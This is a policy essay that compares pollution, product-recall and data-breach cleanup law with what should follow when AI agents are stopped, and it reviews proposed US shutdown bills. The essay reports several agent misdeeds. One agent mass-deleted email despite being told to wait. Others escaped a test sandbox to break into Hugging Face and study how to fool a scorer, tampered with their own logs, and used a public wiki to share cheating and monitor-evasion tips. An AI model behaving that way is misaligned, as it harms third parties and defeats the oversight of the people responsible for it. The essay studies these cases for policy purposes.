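# Cleanup duties after an AI agent is stopped: what environmental, product recall and data-breach law can teach

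## What a stopped AI agent leaves behind, and three laws that require a cleanup

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in other software or in the world, beyond producing text for a reader. It can send email, edit a customer database, place orders or change who has access to an account. A stop requirement is a legal duty to be able to halt such a system, or to halt it when ordered. It deals with what the agent might do next, but leaves open who must find, report, repair and pay for what the agent has already done. Laws on hazardous waste, dangerous products and stolen personal data have imposed cleanup duties like these for decades.

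In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. She explained, in an exchange quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, that the inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation and lost her instruction in doing so. It began moving mail to the trash in bulk. A screenshot that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog includes a command to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of mail to keep. Yue messaged the agent from her phone to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer that hosted it and killed its processes. By then hundreds of emails were in the trash or the archive, and killing the processes did not move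 them back.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a machine-learning model with supporting software, such as memory, that acts mostly by sending commands to tools, many of which are separate software services. When a command succeeds, the service changes records on its own machines, and the change no longer depends on the agent. Stopping the agent prevents further commands, but a payment order can still clear, a recipient can still act on an email, and a second agent can still follow instructions from the first. The changes that outlast the agent are its residual effects.

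Yue's residual effects were mild. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring exactly what an agent changed: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person responsible can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Mail in a trash folder normally meets all three. A message sent to a client fails the third, even if the sender has backups. Waghmare and Sufi also catalogued 536 tools that agents can call, judged that 203 of them do more than read, and put 115 of those 203 in their least reversible class. These are draft judgments, and they may understate how hard the tools' effects are to reverse. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI suggestions, 67 were rated harder to reverse than in the catalogue and six easier.

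### Halting, withdrawing and repairing

People use "shutdown" and "recall" for three different operations. Halting ends a running agent, as Yue did. Withdrawing takes the underlying model or system out of use so that nobody can start another agent with it. Repairing deals with the effects that remain, either by rollback or by a compensating action. Rollback restores a system to its state before the agent acted. A compensating action, such as a correction or a refund, offsets an effect that can't be undone.

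Each can happen without the others. A company can halt one misbehaving agent while thousands of others built on the same model keep working. A developer (the organisation that built the system) can withdraw it from every customer, but the false entries its agents wrote will still be in the customers' databases. A deployer (the organisation that puts an agent to work under its own authority) can correct those entries while the agent is still making new ones.

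The AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, defines "recall" and "withdrawal", and neither definition covers repair. Recall is any measure aimed at returning an AI system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use once deployers have it (European Commission, *Article 3*). Withdrawal is any measure aimed at keeping a system in the supply chain off the market. The 2026 amendments did not change either definition (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 3*).

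The term "recall" comes from product law, where it fits better. The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), defines a recall as a measure to get back a product that consumers already have. Recalling a toaster that can catch fire removes the danger because the danger is in the toaster. Taking back an AI agent removes the source of future harm but, like closing a waste dump, leaves the past harm with whoever received it.

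### Hazardous waste: Love Canal and the Superfund law

Love Canal was an unfinished canal in Niagara Falls, New York, that became a dump for municipal and industrial chemical waste in the 1920s. In 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company, which then owned it, covered the waste with earth and sold the land for one dollar. About 100 homes and a school went up on the site in the late 1950s. In 1978, 25 years after the dumping stopped, chemicals from rotting drums came up into gardens and basements following record rainfall. The *New York Times* reported 82 compounds, 11 of them suspected carcinogens. Beck (1979), then a regional head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote in *The Love Canal Tragedy* that 221 families had moved out or agreed to move.

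Federal law at the time had many rules for how industry should handle new waste. For waste already in the ground, Beck called liability a "missing link" and pointed out that such sites change hands over the years, which makes it hard to tell who should be responsible for them.

In 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), widely called Superfund. It gives the federal government power to clean up contaminated sites and makes the parties connected with them pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025) describes the process. The party responsible for a release of a hazardous substance above a set quantity must report it to a federal reporting centre, which alerts the agency in charge. EPA keeps a National Priorities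 List of the worst sites. It can require the responsible parties to clean up or pay, or it can do the work itself and recover the money from them. If it cannot find those parties, or they cannot pay, a trust fund can cover the cost, within what Congress appropriates.

EPA's *Superfund Liability* lists four classes of responsible party: present owners and operators of a site, those who owned or operated it when the dumping took place, those who produced the waste or arranged its disposal, and transporters who chose the site. Their liability is strict, so careful conduct is no defence. It is also joint and several, so any one of them may have to pay for everything if the harm can't be divided. It covers acts before 1980 as well. The statute does not specify how clean a site must be, and officials decide that site by site. Love Canal came off the priorities list in 2004, after a 21-year cleanup.

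### Dangerous products: recall law

Recall law addresses a different problem, which is that a ban on selling a dangerous product doesn't remove the ones already in people's homes and garages. In the United States, Congress started with cars. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 required manufacturers to notify owners of safety defects, and amendments in 1974 required them to fix the defects free of charge. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration enforces the act. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 created similar duties for household goods and set up the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Companies must report substantial hazards to the commission, which can order them to repair or replace the product or refund buyers.

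The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024, according to the law firm Cooley's guide to the recall rules. National market surveillance authorities enforce it. A manufacturer that has reason to believe one of its products is dangerous must immediately take corrective measures, which can include a recall, and must inform consumers and the authorities. In a recall, it must normally offer consumers a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. The authorities may ask for progress reports and decide when the work is complete.

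American and European recall rules follow roughly the same order: the maker learns of the danger, tells the regulator and the owners, offers a remedy, and answers to the regulator for how the recall goes. Record-keeping done beforehand makes this workable. The EU rules require every product, or at least its packaging or papers, to carry a type, batch or serial number or something equivalent, so that owners can check whether a warning applies to their product.

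### Stolen personal data: breach notification

In April 2002 a hacker broke into computers at California's state payroll department, which held the names, Social Security numbers and salaries of more than 260,000 state employees. InformationWeek reported that about two months passed before the employees learned of it. The legislature responded within the year by passing *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), which took effect in July 2003. The bill's stated reason was that identity thieves open accounts and write bad cheques in other people's names, so victims need to hear soon in order to act quickly and limit the damage.

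Under California's data-breach law, a business or state agency that owns or licenses computerised personal data must notify any California resident whose unencrypted data an unauthorised person has acquired or probably acquired. It must do so without unreasonable delay, though the law allows time to meet police needs, work out the scope of the breach and restore the data system. Customers injured by a violation can sue for damages.

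Skinner, in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, called this the first state breach notification law and argued that it was not yet a suitable template for national legislation. Instead, the other states copied it one by one. In 2018, South Dakota and Alabama became the last of the 50 states to adopt such a law, the National Law Review reported. State attorneys general now do much of the enforcement.

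The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation that controls personal data to report a breach to the national data-protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to individuals is high, the organisation must tell them too. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and raising the threshold for reporting. That proposal was still before a parliamentary committee in July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

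### The working parts

The three bodies of law share six working parts, though they put very different weight on each.

A cleanup starts with finding out what happened, since every later step depends on it. Under CERCLA, the process begins with a report of a release. A manufacturer starts with complaints and batch numbers, and a company that has lost data starts by working out whose data it was. For an agent, the equivalent is an action inventory, which records what the agent did, to which system, when, and who is affected.

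An authority needs notice so it can supervise, and the people affected need it so they can protect themselves. The report of a chemical release goes to the government, the notice under California's 2002 statute goes to the resident, and EU recall law requires notice to both the authority and the people affected.

Breach law is weakest on repair. Superfund money can go toward containing, removing or treating contamination, and a recalled car gets a new part. After a data breach, the company has to restore its own system, but a person whose Social Security number was exposed gets a letter. For AI agents, the tools for repair are immature. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a lasting memory, covered 435 works and found only 27 with any rollback mechanism. Mechanisms that undo outside effects such as payments were rarer still.

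The party paying for a cleanup has an incentive to finish early, so it should not be the only one deciding when the work is done. EPA decides when to take a site off its list, and European authorities can keep a recall open. California's 2002 data-breach statute has no such step, because nothing remains to certify once the notices are sent.

Assigning responsibility means naming in advance who must act. CERCLA holds almost everyone involved with the site responsible. Recall law starts with the manufacturer and extends to importers and distributors. California's data-breach statute requires whoever owns or licenses the data to notify residents, and a firm that only stores the data for someone else must alert the owner immediately. For an AI agent, the first candidates are the developer and the deployer, who will often disagree about which of them should be responsible.

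The party responsible for a cleanup may be bankrupt, untraceable or unwilling to pay. Of the laws described here, only CERCLA has a standing fund for such cases.

### Where the comparison strains

Pollution can seep, as it did at Love Canal, but it spreads outward from one place, so an inspector can drill to find out how far it has gone even if every record is lost. Products travel much further, but a manufacturer knows how many it made and can list their serial numbers. An AI agent's actions have no site to inspect, and there is no list of them unless somebody kept an inventory.

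The effects a stopped agent leaves behind are also spread across systems that other people own. When an agent deleted a software company's database in April 2026, the car-rental firms that relied on it could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports. Those customers were affected third parties who neither built nor deployed the agent and probably didn't know it existed. Chan and colleagues point out that whoever deploys one agent would not observe the effect of malicious code or instructions that the agent passes to another. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, a company that sells a rewind function for agents' changes, told IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) that bank transfers and actions outside a firm's own systems are harder to undo. The technical study *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*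 (2026) similarly finds that all the recovery systems it compares depend on how the outside service treats an action once it has gone through. A deployer cannot enter another company's database to make repairs the way the EPA can send a crew onto contaminated land.

Breach law is the closest fit on this point, because nobody can reliably retrieve copied data either. It therefore focuses on warning people, which makes sense when the harm cannot be repaired but is a poor substitute for correcting a wrong record when that is possible.

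Another difference is what triggers the duty. Each of the older laws applies to something legislators had already marked as a hazard: a listed chemical, an unsafe product, or a Social Security number in the wrong hands. By the time someone stops an agent, most of what it has done may be ordinary work that its deployer wanted, with the harmful changes mixed in. Undoing all of it would also cause damage. In their tests, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit also erased what another writer had legitimately added since. A cleanup duty for agents therefore needs a way to distinguish the remaining effects that should be repaired from those people have already begun to build on.

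## Two incidents of 2026 and who cleaned up after them

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing changed other people's systems several times, and two of these incidents are well documented. In May and June, agents filled DseWiki, a little-used German programming site, with thousands of pages. In July, other agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The owners of the affected systems did most of the repairs, and Hugging Face did much of its work before it knew whose agents had broken in.

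### Hugging Face: the intrusion and the two weeks around it

In early July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software vulnerabilities, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents built on both models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system.

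The earliest agent action that Hugging Face recovered dates from 9 July. The agents entered its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it attributed the intrusion to autonomous AI agents but could not name the model behind them. The company reported it to law enforcement, promised to contact any affected customers or partners, and advised all users to replace their access tokens.

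OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. It did not yet know that the intruders were its own agents. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its research systems, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account on one of OpenAI's servers.

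On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had rebuilt its compromised machines.

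### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face compiled the main action inventory itself. Its forensic timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into some 6,280 clusters. The investigators used Hugging Face's own platform logs and logs from a machine outside both companies that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face recovered only some of the outside machine's logs, while it was fighting off the intrusion. Without the logs it did recover, the inventory would presumably have been much less complete.

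The agents had encrypted many of their commands, so the investigators used AI models to decode and sort them. They started with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face estimated that the work took hours instead of the usual days.

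Much of the inventory needed no repair. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed, and that the agents issued their destructive cloud commands only as simulations. The inventory was therefore mainly useful for finding the much smaller number of actions that had changed or exposed something.

Hugging Face, which could see the attack only from its own side, inferred that the agents had come to steal the answers to the test. At OpenAI's request, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed the episode using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they instead found that the agents already had a way to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that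 they could fool it. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR and Redwood also found that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their actions. An inventory built only from an agent's records would therefore be unsafe, and Hugging Face was right to check the agents' logs against its own.

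OpenAI set the limits of this outside review. The review covered 7 to 13 July, so it left out the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The reviewers had only a few days on site.

### What Hugging Face could and could not repair

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their remaining footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution and checked that its published software was clean. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), reviewed by hundreds of corporate security chiefs, lists the mass replacement of credentials among the measures that worked.

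Replacing a stolen password makes the stolen copy useless, but nothing similar can be done for a stolen file. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, whose names suggested a link to the test. OpenAI's report describes agents downloading a 731 MB private file to OpenAI's own systems and copying rows from a private dataset into a public one. Taking down the public copy reverses the exposure only if nobody downloaded it first. OpenAI would also have to delete any copy on its own systems.

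### The other services

On 28 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during the Hugging Face incident its agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI also mentioned a few more accounts that agents had entered during other evaluations, and said it was notifying the owners of the services. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and launched part of the attack from there. Modal found no compromise of its own platform.

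None of these owners could have worked out everything that had happened alone. Someone who found strange files in a storage account would have had no way to connect them to Hugging Face. OpenAI could make that connection, and it arranged for staff to preserve the agents' publicly accessible files as well as remove them. Responders found the Hugging Face credentials in the preserved files. If they had deleted the files without preserving them, they would have destroyed the evidence they used to work out whom to notify.

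### OpenAI's own cleanup, and the model

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the models, disabled 311 software repositories that the agents had been using to pass messages, and started to rebuild the compromised systems.

OpenAI had dealt with a smaller incident of the same kind two weeks earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal server, responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents were back on the internet by another route.

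The 19 July incident is harder to blame on a bad repair. Agents based on a different research model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a server's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. Switching off the first model would not have prevented this, because any agent that found the material and code could use them.

OpenAI withdrew the main research model in stages. It reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work using that family of models and locked down the weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. A day later it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a smaller part, stayed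 available to customers with its normal safeguards.

Work to stop the test runs began within six hours of the alert, but withdrawing the model took ten days, even though only a small number of OpenAI staff had ever used it. Withdrawing a model with thousands of outside customers would presumably take longer.

### What Hugging Face asked for

On 25 July Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, posted that he had met OpenAI executives and made several requests, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, for researchers to study. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences.

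The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* overstates the second request by presenting it as an invoice. Delangue did not ask for cash or tie the figure to his company's losses, and he had not sued. When the article appeared in late July, OpenAI had not publicly committed to either request.

Delangue said on CBS on 2 August that he wanted the traces because they would show whether a human, system or AI mistake was the cause (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He also wanted companies to be required to disclose attacks by their agents. Fortune (2026) reported that he had asked for a redacted version of the traces. OpenAI did contribute to Hugging Face's post-mortem and gave the company access to its models for defensive work. It later gave transcripts to METR and Redwood, on terms it set.

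OpenAI also spent heavily on its own investigation. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Hugging Face did not give a cost for its own response in its July disclosure.

### DseWiki: deleting pages by hand

DseWiki is a largely dormant wiki for German-speaking programmers that anyone can edit. Agents began posting lists of links there on 24 May, according to Willison's timeline, which is based on the researchers' report. On 2 June a moderator noticed what looked like spam and cleaned it up. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week.

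The agents were using the wiki as a message board to share answers to the tests they were taking and tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The moderator was therefore deleting clutter as well as instructions that other agents could use. On 19 June agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and created backup copies with names starting "ZZZ". Business Today (2026) reported that around then the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

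Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July. The moderator's cleanup went on for five more weeks. It took at least a few minutes every evening, one page at a time, and came to tens of hours of work.

The cleanup was slow, even though these effects should have been among the easiest to reverse. The site was nearly dormant, so there was little legitimate new work to protect, and the moderator could delete pages without anyone else's permission. But the agents had produced pages at machine speed, and a person had to remove them by hand.

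Counts of the activity vary. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits by agents and says about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The two outlets may be counting different things.

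### When OpenAI knew

Outsiders made the inventory in this case. Reuters reported in early September that researchers from a group called Nightingale had found the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after the Reuters report made it public.

OpenAI has been much less clear about when it found out about the wiki edits. Nightingale's report showed that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. From this circumstantial evidence, the researchers inferred that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down, which would mean OpenAI knew by around 22 June. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say in its statement when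 it had learned of the wiki. If the researchers are right, OpenAI took about ten weeks to publicly confirm what it had discovered. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and announced it one day later.

The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act may have required that report. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers had found traces of agents on a dozen more websites. The researchers believed that these agents had permission to use the web, unlike the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Cormac Slade Byrd of Nightingale said the new findings pointed to activity both before and after the period covered in the group's first report.

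### Why OpenAI classed the two events differently

OpenAI treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, notified the owners of affected services and published a 37-page technical report. OpenAI described the wiki activity as misalignment, meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions, and grouped it with behaviour it had already reported in general terms. Its spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident.

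OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted on 26 August, said only in general terms that the company had found rare cases of agents using side channels to collaborate during training. It gave a hypothetical example of a message hidden in web addresses on a shared page. The post did not name DseWiki or mention that anyone outside OpenAI had been left to clean up.

OpenAI appears to rank such events in its statement of 28 July. The compromise of a whole platform, as at Hugging Face, comes first, followed by the misuse of individual accounts. Public services that agents merely used, such as websites for sharing code snippets, come last, and OpenAI notes that neither the platform nor any account was compromised in these cases. An open wiki would probably fall into the last group, since the agents needed no stolen password to edit it.

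That is a sensible way to rank break-ins, but it measures only how the agents got access. DseWiki ranks much higher when judged by what they left behind. Its moderator had weeks of work to do, and the people who could have explained what had happened were at OpenAI.

Another, simpler reason may be outside pressure. Hugging Face had a security team and had already disclosed the intrusion publicly and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping its part private even if it had wanted to. A moderator deleting spam put no comparable pressure on the company.

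OpenAI argued in its defence that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways. That is a fair point, and the lack of a standard also hurt OpenAI internally. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using an internal message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the server outage on 5 July did not understand the significance of the message board, and the evaluations restarted two days later.

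In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that agent behaviour does not always fit traditional safety or security categories. It is adding a protocol that sets out which kinds of misaligned behaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents, require escalation, and who decides whether to notify affected parties. In September it also promised a framework for reporting misalignment incidents. Both the protocol and the framework would be voluntary. The planned triggers are kinds of behaviour and security signals, so a site owner having to clean up would not by itself trigger a notice.

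### The two cases compared

| | Hugging Face | DseWiki |
|---|---|---|
| Who listed the effects? | Hugging Face, for its own systems (about 17,600 actions); OpenAI, for its systems and the other services; METR and Redwood, for the agents' messages and reasoning from 7 to 13 July | Nightingale's researchers, from late August |
| Who learned of it, and when? | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public by 16 July; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July; OpenAI was notifying owners of other services in late July | The moderator noticed on 2 June; the public learned from Reuters in early September; the European Commission received a report on an undisclosed date |
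| Who did the repair? | Hugging Face, on its own systems; OpenAI, on its own systems and the files in the outside storage account | The moderator, page by page |
| Who bore the cost? | Hugging Face, for its own response; OpenAI, for its investigation, at an estimated $4–15 million in computing; OpenAI had not committed to Hugging Face's $100 million request by late July | The moderator, with tens of hours of work |

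## What existing and proposed stop requirements order

OpenAI stopped its test runs and withdrew its research model without an order, and it decided itself whom to warn. Legislators in the United States, Britain and the European Union have written or proposed rules that would make stopping compulsory. Most of these texts detail who can halt a system and how, but contain very little about what the company must then do for people whose systems the agent has already changed.

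The US government has already forced an AI shutdown without a law designed for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access returned the next day, as The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports. The order concerned who could use the models, and neither account suggests that it dealt with work the models had already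 done.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: who and what it covers

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In an announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the sponsors cited the Hugging Face intrusion and complained that the Commerce Department had needed to stretch an export law to deal with Anthropic's models.

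The duties in the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at market prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to outsiders through a programming interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would revise these definitions by rule every year.

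As drafted, the bill would bind a few large developers. Most deployers would have no duties under it, and neither would the maker of a cheaply trained agent that did extensive damage.

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference (running the model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill does not list what the report must contain. The Secretary's rules could require a list of affected systems, but the bill does not oblige them to.

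When writing those rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated scheme in which a company might slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities or suspend it before shutting it down. One listed measure is to move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. This resembles rollback, but it restores an earlier model without undoing the newer one's changes to data.

The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

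- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

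Only the test of deaths and damage measures harm. The others concern how the system behaves toward the people running it, so an incident could qualify without harming any outsider.

### The AI Kill Switch Act: what follows an emergency order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident has occurred, so there may already be something to clean up by then. The company would have to carry out several duties as soon as practicable.

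A company under the order must preserve the model's weights and telemetry. The bill does not define "telemetry", but the word normally means data that a system sends back about its own operation. This clause is the most useful one for a cleanup because investigators could use the data to work out what an agent did. But the bill does not require companies to keep such records before the order, or to share them with the owners of systems that the agent entered.

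It must also notify each operator and user, as far as practicable, of the order and how it might affect them. This is essentially notice of an outage, so a hospital that relied on the model would learn that it needed a substitute. A company whose servers the model had broken into would not be notified unless it was also a customer, and even then the notice would not have to mention the break-in.

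Finally, the company must confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. CISA would then check compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the finding that prompted the order, the actions ordered and the company. Neither the audit nor the report to Congress has to cover the damage.

Under the bill, federal, state and local freedom-of-information laws would also not apply to nonpublic information that a company submits. Someone who suspected that an agent had been in their systems could not use those laws to obtain the 15-day report.

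The bill creates no duty to repair anything and no cleanup fund. The Secretary might still be able to order some cleanup, because the order may demand "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which "may include" the shutdown measures. Read broadly, this could cover deleting stolen files or helping restore altered records. A court would probably resist that reading, because every measure the bill lists restricts the AI system.

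A company that breaks the bill's general rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that violates its emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. The Secretary must consider factors such as the gravity of the violation, the company's culpability and whether it came forward voluntarily. The Attorney General could also sue for "appropriate relief". But the fines and the lawsuits both require a violation of the bill itself, so a company that obeyed a shutdown order at once would owe nothing under it, however much damage its agents had done.

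A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the two incidents of 2026. A covered incident must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, a commentary opposing the bill, argues that this exemption excludes the scenarios that prompted lawmakers to act. The wording is less clear, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and does not define "other structured testing". OpenAI could also have argued that the bill did not cover its main research model because the company never offered that model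 to outsiders.

If the bill had applied, it would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident two days after its monitoring alert. It might have mattered more for DseWiki. If OpenAI knew about the wiki by 22 June, as Nightingale's researchers inferred, its report would have been due by around 7 July, about two months before the story came out. But the report would have gone to Homeland Security, and the moderator would still have deleted pages without knowing where they came from.

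### Other American proposals

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is simpler. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said it would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to include a kill switch, but would let the companies decide whether to use it, A News reported. He did not describe any duties that would apply after a company used the switch. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance the bill, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, blocking it.

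The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September, focuses on finding agents. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for discovering, verifying and controlling them. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, these would include a continuous inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems, checks on who built and operates each one, real-time monitoring, and the ability to revoke an agent's access at any time. NIST would have a year to write the standards. They would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

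An inventory of agents is different from an action inventory, since a company can know which agents it runs without knowing what they did. The proposed standards would also cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions, which come much closer to an action inventory. Such logs would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. The sponsors' summary includes no duty to use the logs afterwards to warn or compensate anyone.

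The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 3 September with Representative Greg Casar as a sponsor, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems and oversee the destruction of any superintelligent one. Its officials would therefore supervise the disposal of the AI itself, much as EPA supervises disposal at a waste site. Companies that broke the ban could face forced dissolution. Dissolving a company would eliminate the party best placed to explain what its systems had done, so any repairs would need to come first.

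Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let the government block a model only when a catastrophe is foreseeable and imminent, meaning over 50 people dead or badly hurt, or damage above $1 billion. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the suspension, and that no other agency could order one.

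This test concerns future harm, so past damage would matter only as evidence of more to come. The threshold is also very high. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident recently disclosed by a leading lab had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Developers would have to report major safety incidents to Commerce, but the draft would override some state laws on incident reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

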